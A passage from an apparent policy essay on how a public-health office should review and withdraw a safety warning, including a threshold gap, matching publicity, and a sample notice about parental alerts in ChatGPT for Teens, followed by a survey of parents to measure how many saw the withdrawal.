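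Meeting a trigger would start a review but wouldn't decide its result. The outside panel that approved the warning would have 60 days to estimate the probability of harm again, and would publish its evidence, its members' interests and any dissents. The office shouldn't demand proof of safety before withdrawing the advice. If it issued the advice because the probability of harm was above 29%, it could withdraw it once the probability fell below, say, 20%. The gap would keep the office from changing its advice with every new study.

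The notice of withdrawal should go to the same newspapers, schools and doctors as the warning, and take up as much space on the website. As the peanut case shows, it should also tell people what to do now. If the alerts passed their tests, for instance, the notice might read:

> We have withdrawn our statement that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm. Two teams have now tested the current version in 600 conversations, and every alert arrived. An alert could still fail, so keep asking your child how they are. In a crisis, call or text 988.

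A month later, the office should survey parents to find out how many have seen the withdrawal notice. If 60% heard the warning and only 20% heard that the office had withdrawn it, at least 40% of parents know only the old advice, and the office should send the notice again.
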